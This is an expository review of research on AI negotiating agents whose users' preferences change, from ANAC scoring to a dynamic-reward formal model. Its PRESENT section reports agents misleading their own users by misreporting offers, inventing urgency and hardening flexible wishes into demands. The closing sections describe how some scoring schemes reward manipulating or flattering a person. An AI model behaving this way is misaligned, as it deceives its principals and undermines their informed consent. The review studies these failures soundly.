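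At the end, ANAC grades each agent by its share of the possible gain over having no deal:

$$\frac{u(o)-r}{\max u-r}$$

where o is the agreement and r the reservation value. A lease with an elevator at €480 earns the tenant's agent (60 − 40)/(170 − 40), or about 0.15. If the elevator is worth €80, the same lease earns (100 − 40)/(210 − 40), or about 0.35.

In 2026 ANAC added an extra point for deception, which the two agents share according to how well each estimates the other's utility function. ANAC scores each estimate from 0 to 1 by comparing its ranking of the possible deals with the true ranking. If one agent's estimate scores 0.9 and the other's scores 0.6, the first agent receives 0.9/1.5 of the point, or 0.6, and the second receives 0.4. This scoring requires a single true ranking for each agent. If an agent's preferences changed during the talks, its opponent could lose part of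 the point for having an outdated estimate, even if nobody had deceived it.

Some of ANAC's other leagues depart from the standard design. In the supply-chain league, which has its own *Call for Submissions*, a factory manager negotiates several trades at once, and the value of one can depend on the others. The manager still seeks profit throughout, so the underlying goal is fixed. The 2026 human league had winners for subjective evaluation as well as individual advantage, according to ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026). For 2027, ANAC plans a league in which an agent and a person negotiate together against a third party. If the person brings her own preferences, entrants will face the problem that the present leagues avoid, but ANAC could instead assign the team a preference profile.

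### Why more questions may not help

An agent can be unsure of a utility function that never changes. If the elevator is always worth €40 to the tenant but she answers carelessly, she may say €25 one day and €55 the next. More questions will help, because the errors tend to cancel out. If the value itself changes, averaging her old answers with new ones pulls the estimate toward her old value.

The landlord first offered the tenant the flat with an elevator and no balcony at €500, then the flat with a balcony and no elevator at €480. Suppose she would have given up the elevator for €40 off the rent before the first offer but wanted €80 off afterwards, as she would if she had started giving losses twice as much weight. A program that asked her equally often before and after that offer averages her answers and uses €60.

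| Value of the elevator | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|
| €40 (before) | 40 | 50 |
| €60 (average) | 60 | 50 |
| €80 (after) | 80 | 50 |

The average doesn't match her preferences at either time, but it is high enough to reverse her original ranking of the two offers. Using it, the program refuses if the landlord offers €50 off the rent to remove the elevator, a trade she would originally have welcomed, and accepts if he offers €70, which she would now refuse.

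A program that tracks its own uncertainty can make the same mistake. Suppose it assumes that her answers vary around a fixed value with a standard deviation of €15, and it has five answers of €40 and five of €80. Starting with no opinion, it will estimate the value at €60 with a standard error of

$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 4.7$$

and will be 95 percent sure that the elevator is worth between €51 and €69. Both of the values she has actually held lie outside that range. Asking her ten more questions, if half the answers again came from each period, would only make the program surer of €60.

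Konishi and colleagues designed their method to estimate what other parties want, but it too treats those preferences as fixed. It starts with a list of possible preference profiles. After each round, it raises the probability of the profiles that best fit the party's latest offer and statements, and lowers the others. Using statements as well as offers reduced the average squared error from 189 to 159. Konishi and colleagues assume that parties lower their demands over time, but the weights in each profile stay the same, so evidence from the first round continues to count. They also assume that parties are broadly truthful about what they want.

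One remedy is to give older answers less weight. If the program moves its estimate halfway to each new answer, three answers of €80 take it from €40 to €60, €70 and then €75. An ordinary average that began with five answers of €40 would need 35 answers of €80 to reach €75. But the program then can't reduce noise much, because its estimate is never more precise than an average of about three answers. A program that discounts old answers quickly will therefore respond to a careless tenant's errors as if they were changes of mind. How quickly it should discount them depends on how much of the variation in her answers is noise.

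### How to tell noise from movement

Asking a person the same question several times, with no offer in between, shows how much their answers vary without one. If the answers have a standard deviation of €15, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about €21. A change of €40 or more would then occur by chance about one time in 17, so asking once before an offer and once after it gives only weak evidence of whether the offer changed the answer. With four answers before and four after, the two averages would differ that much by chance less than once in 5,000 times.

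That calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they won't be if the tenant remembers her earlier answers. The program can make this less likely by asking her to choose between whole leases with different rents, so that she never names a price for the elevator. The order of her answers also matters, because four answers of €40 followed by four of €80 suggest that her preference changed, while answers that alternate between the two suggest noise.

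She may change her answers for reasons unrelated to the offer, such as being tired by Friday or having spent the week climbing stairs to look at other flats. To separate the offer's effect from these influences, the agent could choose at random, each time an offer arrives, whether to question her just before or just after showing it to her. Over many offers, both sets of answers would come from the same stages of the talks, so fatigue and the passing of time should affect them equally.

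Even then, the tenant might raise her price after seeing any offer, perhaps because the flat has started to seem real to her. To find out whether the elevator in the offer caused the increase, a researcher needs a comparison group that saw other offers, as in Gimpel's experiment. A single agent can't choose what the landlord proposes, but a company that runs thousands of agents could randomise which of several available flats it shows each client first.

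None of these tests separates a change of taste from a change of belief. A tenant who learns that the flat is on the fifth floor will give consistently higher answers about the value of an elevator, just as she would if her tastes had changed. Her earlier answer is out of date in either case, but the agent could have predicted the effect of learning the floor if it had known why she wanted an elevator.

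### Letting reasons change preferences

Some researchers have built agents that exchange such reasons. In *Argumentation-based negotiation*, Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues (2004) survey this work and object that conventional agents' preferences are complete before the talks start and stay fixed. They point out that a negotiator may have no settled preference about a product that is new to her, or may have one based on a mistake. A buyer might pay more for a brand of car because she wrongly believes it is safer.

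In their account, a conventional agent reads incoming messages, evaluates proposals, generates its own and sends them. An argument-based agent also evaluates arguments, revises its beliefs or preferences accordingly, and produces and selects arguments to send. After such a revision, it can search a database of earlier proposals and accept one it had rejected.

Arguments can also save time. In one example, a union rejects a pension plan, and management responds with a different pension plan. If the union had explained that it wanted shorter working hours, management could have worked on that instead.

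Rahwan, Sonenberg and Dignum argue in *Towards Interest-Based Negotiation* that agents adopt preferences to pursue goals, so one agent may be able to influence another's preferences. To apply this, the tenant's agent would record why she wants an elevator as well as how much. Suppose she would pay €20 a month for each flight of stairs she avoids. The elevator is worth €40 a month to her if the flat is two flights up and €100 if it is five. Once the landlord's agent mentions the fifth floor, her agent can work out the new figure without asking her.

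However, her valuation of stairs stayed the same throughout. Rahwan and colleagues say that a rational agent would change its preferences only when it receives new information. Their approach therefore handles learning well, but it has no obvious way to represent a tenant who knows all the facts and has just got used to the idea of an elevator. She has no new reason to give for her change in preference, and the landlord may not have offered her one.

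Arguments are also a poor tool for setting amounts. Fossey and colleagues explain that there may be equally compelling reasons for a low price and for early delivery, but these don't tell an agent how much of one to give up for the other. They found no existing approach that chose offers on several issues by argument alone. In their design, agents use an additive function to choose an offer and arguments to check whether it fits each side's beliefs, which may include ethical or legal principles. A new argument can make a blocked offer acceptable, but it doesn't change the offer's score. So about two decades after the survey by Rahwan and colleagues, a system built around arguments still relied on fixed utilities for its trade-offs.

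### Gimpel's three proposals

Gimpel proposed that negotiation support systems might warn users about attachment. He also proposed that they should ask for users' preferences again at the end if users are to accept an improved deal, and should delay suggesting improvements if the change in preferences is temporary. His experiment did not test any of these proposals.

A warning that offers can create attachment is easy to give, but the tenant may not be able to act on it. If she feels that the elevator is worth €80, she still won't know how much of that to subtract. The warning would probably work better before the landlord's first offer, when she could write down her limits and her reasons for them.

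Asking again would prevent a program from recommending a trade based on outdated answers. Gimpel avoided asking anyone twice in his own experiment, but that is partly compatible with asking again here, because a program looking for an improvement needs only a good second answer, while a researcher measuring change needs both answers to be good. The tenant's memory of her first answer could still distort her second.

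The third proposal assumes that the attachment will fade. Suppose the tenant has signed for the flat with an elevator, and the landlord offers to take €60 off the rent if he can switch the elevator off. On the day she signs, she refuses because she wants €80. If a month later she is back to wanting €40, she accepts. The program could find out by asking her again after a few weeks, but waiting helps only if both sides can still reopen the deal. A tenant who has moved in may also have become attached to the elevator by using it.

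Gimpel also suggested that a system could recommend offers that keep the other side from becoming attached to particular terms. This would help the system's user, but if both sides used such a system, each would avoid mentioning terms it might later want to withdraw, and they could miss trades that would have benefited both.

### The case for keeping the function fixed

A fixed additive function is easy to compute with. Ten issues with five options each give 9,765,625 possible agreements, but a program can rank them all using only 50 option scores and ten weights. If preferences could depend in any way on past offers, this would become infeasible. The 180 contracts in Inspire's bicycle exercise allow about 34 trillion possible series of six offers, and each series could lead to a different ranking. The objection is weaker if preferences change by a simple rule. For example, a program could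 summarise the history in four numbers by keeping a reference point for each of the exercise's four issues.

A fixed utility function is also easier to audit. If the tenant complains that her agent rejected a good lease, she can compare the lease's score with the threshold and see whether the agent followed her instructions. An agent that revises her preferences as it goes could justify almost any decision afterwards. Argument-based agents can be harder still to check. Rahwan and colleagues describe one, designed by Sarit Kraus and others, that evaluates whether a request conflicts with its intentions, how convincing the argument is and how useful agreeing would be. Rahwan and colleagues could not tell from the published description how the agent combined the three.

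The strongest reason to keep the function fixed is to prevent manipulation. Suppose the landlord offered an elevator five times, and the tenant's agent responded by raising its value for one from €40 to €80 a month. Just by repeating himself, the landlord would have added €40 a month to the most the agent would pay for a flat with an elevator. An agent with a fixed function would keep the value at €40. ANAC's deception point has already given designers a reason to build programs that mislead the other side's estimates. If an agent learned its own principal's wishes from the other side's offers, designers could try to mislead it about those wishes too.

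But a fixed function protects the tenant only if it was right at the start, and it may reflect only how somebody first asked the question. An agent could keep most of the protection by changing the function only when she privately tells it to and by saving a dated copy of each version. It would not need to question her after every offer. At €510, the flat with an elevator beats her outside option if she values the elevator at more than €50. Her original value was €40, so a small change would reverse the decision, and the agent should ask before it walks away. At €560, she would have to value the elevator at more than €100, so the agent could probably refuse without asking. When it does ask, it should have her choose between the two leases, since suggesting a price for the elevator could change her answer.

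## Tests of AI agents whose users have unsettled preferences

An agent that checks with a tenant before refusing a lease has to tell her something about the negotiation, and what it tells her may affect her answer. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers had agents built on large language models bargain or shop for a user. In most of the experiments about unsettled preferences, another language model played the user, following instructions about the user's preferences, which limits what these experiments can show about how people's preferences change.

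### Agents that harden a user's wishes

Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared the same negotiations with and without a user whom the agent could consult. The model GPT-5.6 Terra played the user. Their framework, PRESENT, covers seven games, including the sale of a bicycle and the division of camping supplies, and they ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models. The agent's instructions stated the preferences when there was no user, but when there was one, the agent had to ask about them in a private conversation, could ask again during the talks, and needed the user's consent to a deal.

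Agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents without one. They made smaller concessions and more often presented a flexible wish as a fixed demand (in 17.35 percent of runs, compared with 2.92 percent without a user). One user had described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. Pan and colleagues count this separately from misbehaviour because it can be a legitimate bargaining tactic. Presenting wishes this way correlated only weakly with users' earnings (0.08).

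In the lease example, the tenant might tell her agent that she would like an elevator but would take €40 off the rent instead. If the agent tells the landlord that she won't sign without an elevator, he will stop proposing flats that don't have one, and she may never hear about the bare flat at €430 that she would have liked best. If Gimpel is right about attachment, a week of offers that all include an elevator may also make her value it more, which would make the agent's exaggeration partly true.

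Agents also misbehaved towards their own users in 14.3 percent of the games with a user. Usually they misreported the negotiation (13.0 percent). One agent pushed its user to accept a price by claiming that the seller would not go lower, though the seller had never said so. Agents invented urgency less often (2.5 percent). One agent said it would close the deal in two minutes unless its user objected, although the game had no time limit.

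These averages hide large differences between models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, misbehaved towards its user in half of its games, and GPT-5.6 Terra in only 1.6 percent. The seven models other than Haiku averaged about 9 percent. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the transcripts, and its judgments mostly matched those of a researcher who marked 20 of the negotiations by hand. But Sol belongs to the same family as the two models with the lowest rates, so the ranking of the models is less certain than the finding that some of them mislead their users.

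When the user answered every question with something like "I'll leave it to you", the gain in earnings disappeared, but agents still misbehaved towards the user in 8.6 percent of games. Much of the misbehaviour arose when the agent asked for consent. In a further test with four of the models, removing the request for consent cut the rate from 13.4 to 4.3 percent. Letting the user read the whole exchange between the agents did not reduce the rate.

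This complicates the advice that an agent should ask the tenant before it walks away from a deal, because the agent could misdescribe the offer when it asks. Giving her the landlord's exact terms alongside the agent's summary would help, but PRESENT can't show how much, because a simulated user may not check a transcript the way a worried tenant would.

PRESENT is good evidence that agents put pressure on their users' preferences, but it can't show whether that pressure changes what a person wants. The buyer of the bicycle earns $750 minus the price, whatever the agent tells him. An agent could mislead him into accepting a worse price, but it couldn't make him value the bicycle more. In five of the seven games, the payout depends on a single number, so a human player couldn't have revealed a change in trade-offs.

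### Features a shopper has no opinion about yet

A user may also have no answer when the agent asks about a preference. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) proposes a model of such users, called CoPref. The model covers shopping, so nobody makes counteroffers, but a tenant's agent faces the same difficulty when it first asks her what she wants.

CoPref divides the features of a product into three types, using a distinction from 1970s economics. A shopper can state a preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as somebody asks. For an "experience" feature, she needs to see examples first. For a "credence" feature, such as the choice between two unfamiliar fabrics, she needs an explanation. For the tenant, the rent might be a search feature, the light in the living room an experience feature, and the type of heating a credence feature. A feature's type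 can differ from person to person, since a heating engineer could state a preference about the heating without an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater. The questions covered ten features, such as the neckline and the material, and people could ask for examples or an explanation instead of answering. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44 percent asked for both kinds. People went on to state a preference 85 percent of the time after seeing examples and 75 percent of the time after reading an explanation.

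This is decent evidence that people lack ready answers about some features of ordinary products, but weaker evidence about how they arrive at one. The researchers counted any preference that a participant typed in, and did not test whether she would give the same answer the next day. They also did not ask any group the question again without help, so some people might have answered simply because they were asked twice. Randomly assigning people to see different sweaters would have been more informative. If those who saw chunky sweaters first ended up wanting chunkier ones, that would show that the examples shaped the preference as well as prompted it.

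Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark, CoShop, in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated users. Each user starts with opinions about only a few features. The agent can ask questions, show examples or explain things for up to five turns, and then it recommends five items. The user picks one, judging only by the features it has formed preferences about by then. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

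Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6 percent of the time with users who were still forming them. Two difficulties contribute to this drop. The agent has to find out the preferences itself, and it can't learn all of them by asking. Results for GPT-5.2 isolate the effect of the second difficulty. It succeeded 57.0 percent of the time with users who could answer any question, and 27.7 percent of the time when some features required examples or explanations.

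The agents asked many questions and showed examples but typically explained nothing. They also described their examples incompletely, often repeating what the user had already asked for. When the researchers replaced one model's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent. The models in CoShop are older than those in PRESENT, so newer agents may do better.

CoPref fits the idea of discovered preferences better than that of constructed preferences, which Saracay and colleagues use to describe its users. Each user has a fixed, hidden target item and "forms" a preference about a feature by finding out what value the target has. Once formed, the preference never changes. An agent's choice of examples can affect how soon the user finds the target, but it cannot make the user want something else. In the annoying-noise experiments, by contrast, the order in which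 people encountered the prices affected what they asked for. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may be less stable than their model assumes.

The hidden target makes it possible to score an agent as right or wrong. If a shopper could have come to want either of two sweaters, depending on which one the agent described first, there would be no single correct recommendation. The target also probably includes preferences the shopper doesn't have, because the benchmark counts every listed feature of a purchased item as a preference, about 37 on average for clothing and 88 for films. A customer may have bought a vegan sweater without knowing or caring that it was vegan.

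The method for sorting features into types is also rough. It compares how often a feature appears in a customer's past purchases with how often it appears in the rest of the catalogue. As a result, the benchmark treats a book's author as a credence feature for every user, even though readers can often say whose novels they like without an expert's help. The size of the drop in success therefore depends on some doubtful assumptions, but the finding that agents explain too little does not.

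### Preferences that new information triggers

Another benchmark, *ACCORD* (2026), includes preferences that a user has to abandon or that arise only during the conversation. Its agents buy products in a simulated shop or book trips for simulated users, in 100 scenarios of each kind. It distinguishes four situations, which it calls preference dynamics:

- The user has a firm preference but doesn't mention it until asked.
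- The user has an unmentioned preference but is flexible about it.
- The user wants something that is unavailable, and names a fallback only after the agent says so.
- The user forms a preference only when the agent mentions the relevant fact.

The last kind is a "triggered" preference. For example, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates may decide she wants them when the agent mentions a shoe that has them. The agent can't discover this preference by asking what she wants, so it has to describe the options well enough for her to notice the plates.

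No agent satisfied every preference in as many as 30 percent of the scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest overall. Its average scores under the standard prompt, where 1 means full satisfaction, were:

| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Unavailable, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

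Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy them. Triggered preferences were by far the hardest in the shop, where no model scored above 0.30 on them, but there were only about 35 across the 100 scenarios, so the exact figures are uncertain. In the travel test, Claude found unavailable preferences slightly harder than triggered ones. An agent booking travel chooses among about 14 options of each type, and only one satisfies everything, so it can satisfy a triggered preference by luck if it picks that option for other reasons. This is much less likely in the shop, which has more than a million products.

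The researchers also tried prompting agents to decide, before every step, whether they were unsure and should consult the user. This barely changed what most of the stronger models did. Claude satisfied every preference slightly more often in the shop and slightly less often in travel. The weakest model, Llama 3.1, asked so many questions that it completed only 22.5 percent of its travel tasks, down from 95.7 percent.

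*ACCORD* comes closer than CoShop to the tenant's situation, because its users can want something at the end that they did not ask for at the start. But the researchers wrote every preference and fallback into the scenario beforehand. A simulated user with a triggered preference is instructed to hide it until the agent mentions the right fact. The user wants the carbon-fibre plates equally whether the agent mentions them enthusiastically or in passing. In one scenario, the triggered preference was for a pack of exactly 19 servings of protein powder, and few people would discover such a preference on hearing the number.

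Most of these changes are also compatible with a fixed utility function. A person who prefers strawberry to vanilla will take vanilla when there is no strawberry, but her ranking of the two flavours stays the same. The runner learned a fact about shoes, just as the tenant learned that her flat was on the fifth floor. When preferences are unavailable, the agent and its user engage in a kind of bargaining over which wish to give up, but there is no opposing party such as a landlord. An agent that handled all four situations perfectly could still fail a tenant who knew every fact about the flat and had grown attached to the elevator.

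### Whether people can tell an agent what they want

Human users bring their own uncertainty, so researchers don't have to script it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. Afterwards they made 13 new choices themselves. The researchers gave one agent each person's earlier choices and another agent the written instructions, then compared both agents' predictions with the new choices. Either agent's choice could determine a participant's bonus, which gave participants a reason to take both the choices and the instructions seriously.

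The agent that saw the person's earlier choices was right 74 percent of the time, and the one that read the instructions was right 71 percent of the time. An agent that knew nothing about the person was right 65 percent of the time, so the information helped only modestly in either form. Two well-selected earlier choices were enough for an agent to match the one that read the instructions. The experiment somewhat supports having the tenant choose between whole leases instead of asking her to explain what she wants, although a lottery is much simpler than a lease.

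Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. When a model wrote the instructions using only the person's choices, accuracy rose to 73 percent. People were poor judges of which method served them better. Among those for whom one agent did better than the other, 56 percent picked the better one, which is not reliably above chance.

The written instructions did worst for people whose choices conflicted with the standard theory of risk. For example, someone may prefer a sure prize of M dollars to an 80 percent chance of a bigger prize H, but prefer a 20 percent chance of H to a 25 percent chance of M. If winning nothing is worth zero, the first choice implies that

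$$U(M)>0.8\,U(H)$$

and dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 U(M) > 0.2 U(H), which contradicts the second choice. A person who chooses this way may still follow a fixed rule, such as one that gives extra weight to certainty. But the rule is more complicated, and she may find it hard to describe to an agent.

This experiment observed people's choices before and after they instructed an agent, but it can't show the effect of bargaining because there was no negotiation in between. Writing the instructions might itself have changed the later choices. A person who has just written "always take the safer option" may feel bound to act on it, which would make her instructions look like a better description of her original preferences than they were. Everyone wrote instructions, so there is no comparison group for checking this.

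Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2025), had people write instructions for agents that then negotiated on their behalf as buyers or sellers. In a description of his talk on the study, Imas says that the outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves, even though the agents shared a model. People's gender and personality helped explain the results, although the agents had no information about either.

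Imas, Lee and Misra use the term "machine fluency" for a person's ability to get an agent to follow her objectives, and they found that people differ widely in it. *Agentic Interactions* (2025), a set of notes on a talk about the work, describes a task of buying or selling cars and contrasts prompts that only set strict limits, such as a maximum price, with richer instructions. Machine fluency presupposes that a person has an objective to convey. If she has never thought about what an extra year of warranty is worth, more fluent instructions may only express a preference she made up while writing them.

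Larger tests are less relevant to unsettled preferences. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports that 286 people wrote prompts for a competition that produced 182,812 negotiations between agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on that competition, found that behaviour linked to warmth was correlated with more deals, and long conversations with more failures.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations without human principals, giving the agents payoff formulas and using instructions to vary their patience. In their design, patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A firm can therefore make its agent bargain patiently even when delay is expensive for the firm. This changes the agent's tactics but not what each outcome is worth to the firm.

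### When users overrule the agent

People may also reveal something about their preferences when they reject an agent's advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, with a different kind of help available in each. An "Advisor" proposed a move that the player could change, a "Coach" commented on the player's own plan, and a "Delegate" made the move without asking. Players could also ignore the help and act alone.

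When asked which they would want in future, 44 percent of participants chose the Advisor, 19 percent the Delegate, and 21 percent no help at all. Yet the groups with access to the Delegate seemed to do best. They achieved about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than earlier groups without AI, which had achieved about 54 percent. This evidence is limited because the difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.10), and the groups without AI came from a previous study, so access to AI was not randomly assigned.

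Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a "human filter". Players given good advice often changed or ignored it, and went back to cautious trades such as one chip for one chip. These choices count as mistakes because the experimenters had assigned each player a value for every colour, as in the payoff tables of earlier laboratory studies. In a real negotiation, the same behaviour could mean the agent was wrong. If the tenant deletes the elevator from a proposal her agent has drafted, she may be giving up a gain out of caution, or she may have realised that she would rather have the money.

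The preference for the Advisor also concerns how a deal is reached, which Curhan and colleagues found negotiators care about in its own right. Many who chose it said they liked to keep control. A tenant who would give up €10 a month to make her own decisions is not making an error, but the chip game cannot record the value she places on deciding for herself. Zhu and colleagues' questionnaires covered satisfaction, mental effort and the preferred kind of help, but not what the chips were worth to players.

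### A marketplace with real belongings

Participants brought their own valuations to Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a one-week marketplace for employees at the company's San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part in the 2026 trial, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and the prices they had in mind. According to Liang and Xu, agents then bargained over the employees' actual possessions without consulting them further.

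According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the agents made 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total, or a little over $20 each. Some people's agents used a stronger model, Claude Opus, and others used a weaker one, Claude Haiku. Sellers with Opus received $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice that they were worse off.

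That last result fits the earlier evidence that satisfaction is a poor guide to the terms of a deal. Someone who sells a lamp for $18 cannot know that another agent would have got $21. The result is weaker evidence about whether her valuation changed. Her target price came from an interview, and a person who has never priced her old lamp may have settled on a figure only because Claude asked for one. To find out whether the bargaining then changed that figure, the researchers would have had to ask her again, preferably about a similar lamp that had not been for sale.

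### Before and after an agent bargains

No published experiment appears to have measured how much people valued the terms of a deal both before and after an AI agent bargained for them. The simulated users in PRESENT, CoShop and *ACCORD* followed formulas or scripts, and the chip traders were assigned their values. Ellis and Huang measured choices twice, but their study involved no negotiation. The main results reported from *Agentic Interactions* and Project Deal concern the deals agents reached, not changes in what their principals wanted.

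Bargaining through an agent may not change preferences the way face-to-face bargaining does. In Gimpel's experiment, students saw every offer themselves. If the landlord offers an elevator five times and only the tenant's agent sees the offers, the tenant has no chance to get used to the idea, so delegation may protect her from becoming attached to it. If the agent reports each offer to her, she may become attached, and the wording of the reports may matter as much as the offers. PRESENT's users normally learned about the talks only from their agents, so they were in this second position.

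An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to see every offer, to read an agent's summaries, or to see only the final contract. Within each group, the researcher would repeat Gimpel's comparison between a landlord who always offers an elevator and one who never does, and could question some people before the talks as well. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of €15 and the offers shift them by €8, the difference between Gimpel's two elevator groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that shift at the usual 5 percent level, each of the six groups would need about

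$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 15^2}{8^2}\approx 55$$

people, or 330 in all. Zhu and colleagues recruited 324. It would take about twice as many to show that an €8 shift among people who saw every offer disappeared among those who saw only the contract.

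## Which of a principal's changing preferences an agent should serve

Even if an experiment showed exactly how a landlord's offers change what a tenant wants, her agent would still need a rule for responding to the change. Suppose the landlord has withdrawn the flat with an elevator and now offers one with a balcony and no elevator at €480 a month. Her alternative is a flat elsewhere with an elevator and no balcony at €515. On Monday, she valued an elevator at €40 a month, so the landlord's offer scored 50 and the other flat 25. By those preferences, the agent should accept. By Friday, after a week of offers with elevators, she values one at €80, which raises the other flat's score to 65, so the agent should refuse. But if her attachment to an elevator fades once she has moved in, she will be paying €35 a month more for the flat that scores lower.

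Even if the agent knew her exact valuation at each of these times, some valuations would imply that it should have refused and others that it should not have, so someone would still have to decide which one counts.

### A model of a person who changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model for such cases, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action, receives a score called a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. A single reward function gives all the scores. The dynamic version has five parts:

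$$M=\langle S,\Theta,A,T,R_\theta\rangle$$

S is the set of states the world can be in, and A is the set of actions the agent can take. Θ is the set of mental states the person can be in, each with its own reward function R_θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the joint probability that the world's next state is s′ and the person's is θ′, given their current states s and θ and the agent's action a. The agent's actions can therefore change both the world and the person's mental state.

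For the tenant, s records which leases are available, and θ is the value she puts on an elevator, either 40 or 80. The agent can accept, refuse or show her an offer, and showing her enough offers with elevators may move θ from 40 to 80. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no plan of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The tenant's situation is normatively ambiguous because accepting is best under her Monday reward function and refusing is best under her Friday one.

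Two of their examples show why the model alone can't resolve the ambiguity. In one, software can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He initially scores this at −100 and being left alone at 10. After seeing some, he becomes a believer and scores seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. In the other example, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise while she is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but she favours them once she has energy. The two examples have the same structure and numbers, yet many people would want the software to leave Bob alone and the trainer to nudge Diana. No rule based only on the numbers can give both answers.

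A fixed utility function that covers the history of the talks as well as the lease would not avoid the problem. Carroll and colleagues prove that such a function always exists once somebody has chosen how to score each possible history, but the dispute is about how to score them.

### Eight ways to score the agent

Three obvious ways to score the agent differ only in which θ they use:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

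An agent could judge every step by the preferences the person had at the start, by those she has at that step, or by those she has at the end. Carroll and colleagues compare these three standards with five others and find a fault in all eight.

| Objective | Preferences that judge the agent | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Those at the start | Can lock a person into old preferences |
| Real-time | Those at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
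| Final | Those at the end | Ignores objections to how she came to hold them |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the agent | Rules out helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | Those at this step, ignoring later steps | Makes agents less capable, and they may still influence her |
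| Privileged | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All she could come to have, each of which must favour the agent over inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time scoring can reward an agent for influencing what a person wants, although it seems respectful because it measures how satisfied the person is at each moment. Over three steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while leaving him alone scores 30. The tenant's agent could have a similar incentive. Over a twelve-month lease, the landlord's flat scores 600 points whatever she thinks of elevators. The flat elsewhere scores 65 points for each month she is attached to having an elevator and 25 for each month she isn't, so it scores higher overall if the attachment lasts at least eight months. An agent scored this way would have a reason to prolong the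 attachment, perhaps by regularly reminding her of the stairs she doesn't have to climb.

Final scoring makes influence easier still, because Bob's first objection never counts. Carroll and colleagues compare final scoring with the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which the model learns to produce finished answers that people rate highly. They suggest this training may encourage a model to flatter people or hide information from them.

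Initial scoring seems to remove the agent's incentive to change a person's preferences, since her original preferences remain the standard, but the agent may still change them as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An agent that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he was unhappy throughout. "Initial" also refers only to the time when the agent learned the person's preferences. If it learned Bob's after he had become a believer, it would work to keep him one.

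ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. It allows a plan π only if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta$$

where EU_θ is the expected total score under θ and π_noop is the plan of doing nothing. Among the plans that pass, it looks for one that no other passing plan improves on for some θ without being worse for another. If doing nothing means that the tenant takes the flat elsewhere, the agent must not accept the landlord's offer, because at €80 she would lose by it. It would then obey a veto from preferences that she may hold for only a month. If her alternative were a flat with neither amenity at €475, which scores 25 at either valuation, the landlord's offer would pass easily. So this caution protects whatever the tenant would get by default, which in a negotiation may have little to do with what is good for her.

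### When the agent helps to form the preferences that judge it

Carroll and colleagues say that an agent influences a person if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had always done nothing. This definition works well enough for a video site, which someone can imagine switching off. It gives an odd result for the tenant, because without an agent the landlord's offers would have reached her directly. An agent that kept her from becoming attached by sparing her the repeated offers would count as influencing her. Under constrained real-time scoring, the agent could not protect her this way and would have to let her become as attached as she would have been without it.

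The agent can also affect her preferences before she is asked to decide. It chooses which packages to propose, and a landlord who hears repeated requests for an elevator will probably send offers that include one. It also chooses which replies to pass on, how often to do so, and which terms to put first. It can do all this without lying, though some agents have misled their users when asking for consent to a deal.

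Making an agent short-sighted helps only partly. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead can't carry out a long campaign of persuasion, and the benefits of persuasion have less time to outweigh the effort. But clickbait can attract clicks immediately, and a short-sighted system ignores the trust it will lose later. Carroll and colleagues therefore find no planning horizon that is safe in general. An agent that cared only about the tenant's approval today might describe each offer in whatever way pleased her most, even with no plan to change what she wants.

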